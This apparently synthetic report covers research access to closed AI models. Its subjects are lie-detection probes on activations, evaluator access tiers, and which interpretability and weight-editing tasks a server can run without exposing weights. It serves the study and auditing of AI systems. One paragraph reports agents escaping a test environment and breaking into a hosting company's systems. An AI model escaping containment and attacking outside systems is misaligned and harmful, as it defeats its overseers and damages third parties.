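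The third task was to detect lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all of the benefit came from the hidden layer closest to the output, which added 0.13 on average. Every further layer added 0.01 or less, although one model, Mistral, kept improving with deeper access. Additional data made up for much of the missing access:

| What the lie detector could use | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
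|---|---|---|
| Text and logprobs | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

This is encouraging for narrow grants because the detector did not use the full activations. Goyal and colleagues averaged each layer's activations over the reply and compressed the result to 256 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, the data for 3,000 transcripts would take up 1.5 MB, compared with 60 MB for one uncompressed vector per transcript from the reference model.

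The detectors did much worse on kinds of lies they had not seen in training. With all layers and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. More access sometimes made this worse, probably because the detector learned details specific to one kind of lie. Access to only a fixed lie detector would therefore not be enough for researchers, who need to train their own detectors on new examples. They can do this on the server.

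### What outside evaluators get

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels in January 2026 to make that term more concrete. Each level includes the access from the one before it:

| Level | Access to the model | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | text, including the model's written reasoning; versions without safety training; filters that evaluators can switch off | at least 20 business days |
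| 2 | fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, logprobs, sampling settings, responses from the filters | at least 20 business days |
| 3 | activations, gradients, custom losses, full access to the filters | more than 20 business days |

Higher levels also include more information about training data, safeguards and the company's own tests. Charnock and colleagues based the levels on published evaluations, earlier research and conversations with experts. They did not test whether evaluators find more at higher levels.

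Current practice falls short even of level 1 in some respects. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4, and Charnock and colleagues knew of no company that had given anyone more than 20 business days. Companies had occasionally allowed fine-tuning or returned logprobs, as in level 2. No outside evaluator had tried level 3 on a closed model. Charnock and colleagues think companies could clearly provide level 2 access now, but they acknowledge that they had only public information and that the code can be interpreted in other ways.

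The levels are a poor guide to how much access reveals. A grant that returns only one probe score per prompt would belong to level 3 because it uses activations. Level 2 includes logprobs, from which Carlini and colleagues calculated the width of commercial models, and fine-tuning on correct answers, which exposed Cedar. A company could therefore offer some of level 3 before all of level 2.

Charnock and colleagues also doubt that one aspect of access can replace another. For example, a week of access to activations may be useless to someone who needs a month to build the test. Goyal and colleagues are more optimistic about trade-offs, and their results with lie detectors partly support this view. Thirty times as many transcripts nearly made up for a missing hidden layer. But no amount of data helped an auditor with access only to a classifier's final decisions, so a company may not always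 be able to offer more queries in place of deeper access.

Outside investigators had very little access even after a serious incident. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that they had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not send prompts to the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

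### How much research fits

An AI safety researcher guessed in 2025 that most fine-tuning at frontier companies runs beside the weights. He also thought that most machine-learning research and engineering at these companies, perhaps the vast majority, could be done without access to the weights of powerful models. His main exception was interpretability, but supporters of submitted hooks replied that access to the residual stream would be enough for most interpretability work too. Neither side had a count to support its estimate, and one participant suggested going through the important techniques one by one.

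In their auditing study, Sheshadri and colleagues used five activation tools, each of which worked at a single layer, either 40 or 50. Cywiński and colleagues, in theirs, also read activations or added random noise at one chosen layer. A server could perform all of these operations and return text, a list of features or a few likely tokens.

How much output is returned still matters. Both studies used the logit lens, which multiplies the residual stream at a middle layer by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens the model favours at that point. An auditor needs only the top few tokens, and returning scores for the whole vocabulary together with the raw vectors would let them work out the unembedding matrix.

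Interpretability also includes circuit tracing, in which researchers try to find out which attention heads and feed-forward blocks produce an answer, and in what order. Patching and attribution scores can show which parts matter without revealing any vectors. But to explain what a part does, researchers often examine its weights, or its inputs and outputs together, and a provider that keeps its model secret has good reason to refuse both. The optimistic replies therefore look right for probes, steering and most auditing, but only partly right for circuit tracing.

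Editing weights is less of an exception than it seems. Suppose a researcher wants a model to place the Louvre in Rome. If *k* is the activation that enters a matrix *W₀* when the model processes "Louvre", and *u* is the change she wants in the matrix's output, she can use

$$W' = W_0 + \frac{u\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad W'k = W_0k + u$$

Inputs orthogonal to *k* give the same output as before. The added term has rank 1, so it is a very small LoRA adapter. For a square matrix in the reference model, *u* and *k* together take up 40 KB. The server can calculate *k* from the prompt, apply the edit for this researcher only and remove it when her grant expires. She never needs to see *W₀*. No small adapter can represent the deletion of half of a model's weights, so somebody has to run that code where the weights are held.

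The table gives the smallest grant with which a researcher could do useful work on each task. She would often be glad of more.

| Research task | Smallest sufficient grant | What remains impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing through text | prompts in any format, including partly written answers; text comes back | reliably finding narrow behaviours that nobody thinks to test |
| Probe training | labelled prompts; the server trains the probe and returns scores | inspecting raw vectors to explain a false alarm |
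| Steering | one uploaded vector of 20 KB, added at one layer; text comes back | following the effect through the later layers |
| Sparse autoencoder training | uploaded text; the server trains a standard autoencoder and returns scores and examples for named features | inventing a new type of autoencoder without the provider's help |
| Circuit tracing | patching results and attribution scores that the server calculates | confirming from the weights what a head or block computes |
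| Reinforcement learning experiments | sampling, built-in losses and updates to an adapter that stays on the server | losses on whole activations, new architectures, full fine-tuning |
| Capability elicitation by fine-tuning | a managed job with a few correct answers; text or test scores come back | being sure that the model had the ability before training |
| Weight editing: changing one fact | a rank-1 adapter on the server; text comes back | reading the original matrix |
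| Weight editing: deleting or compressing weights | an approved script in a sandbox that releases only test scores | taking the altered model away or examining it freely |
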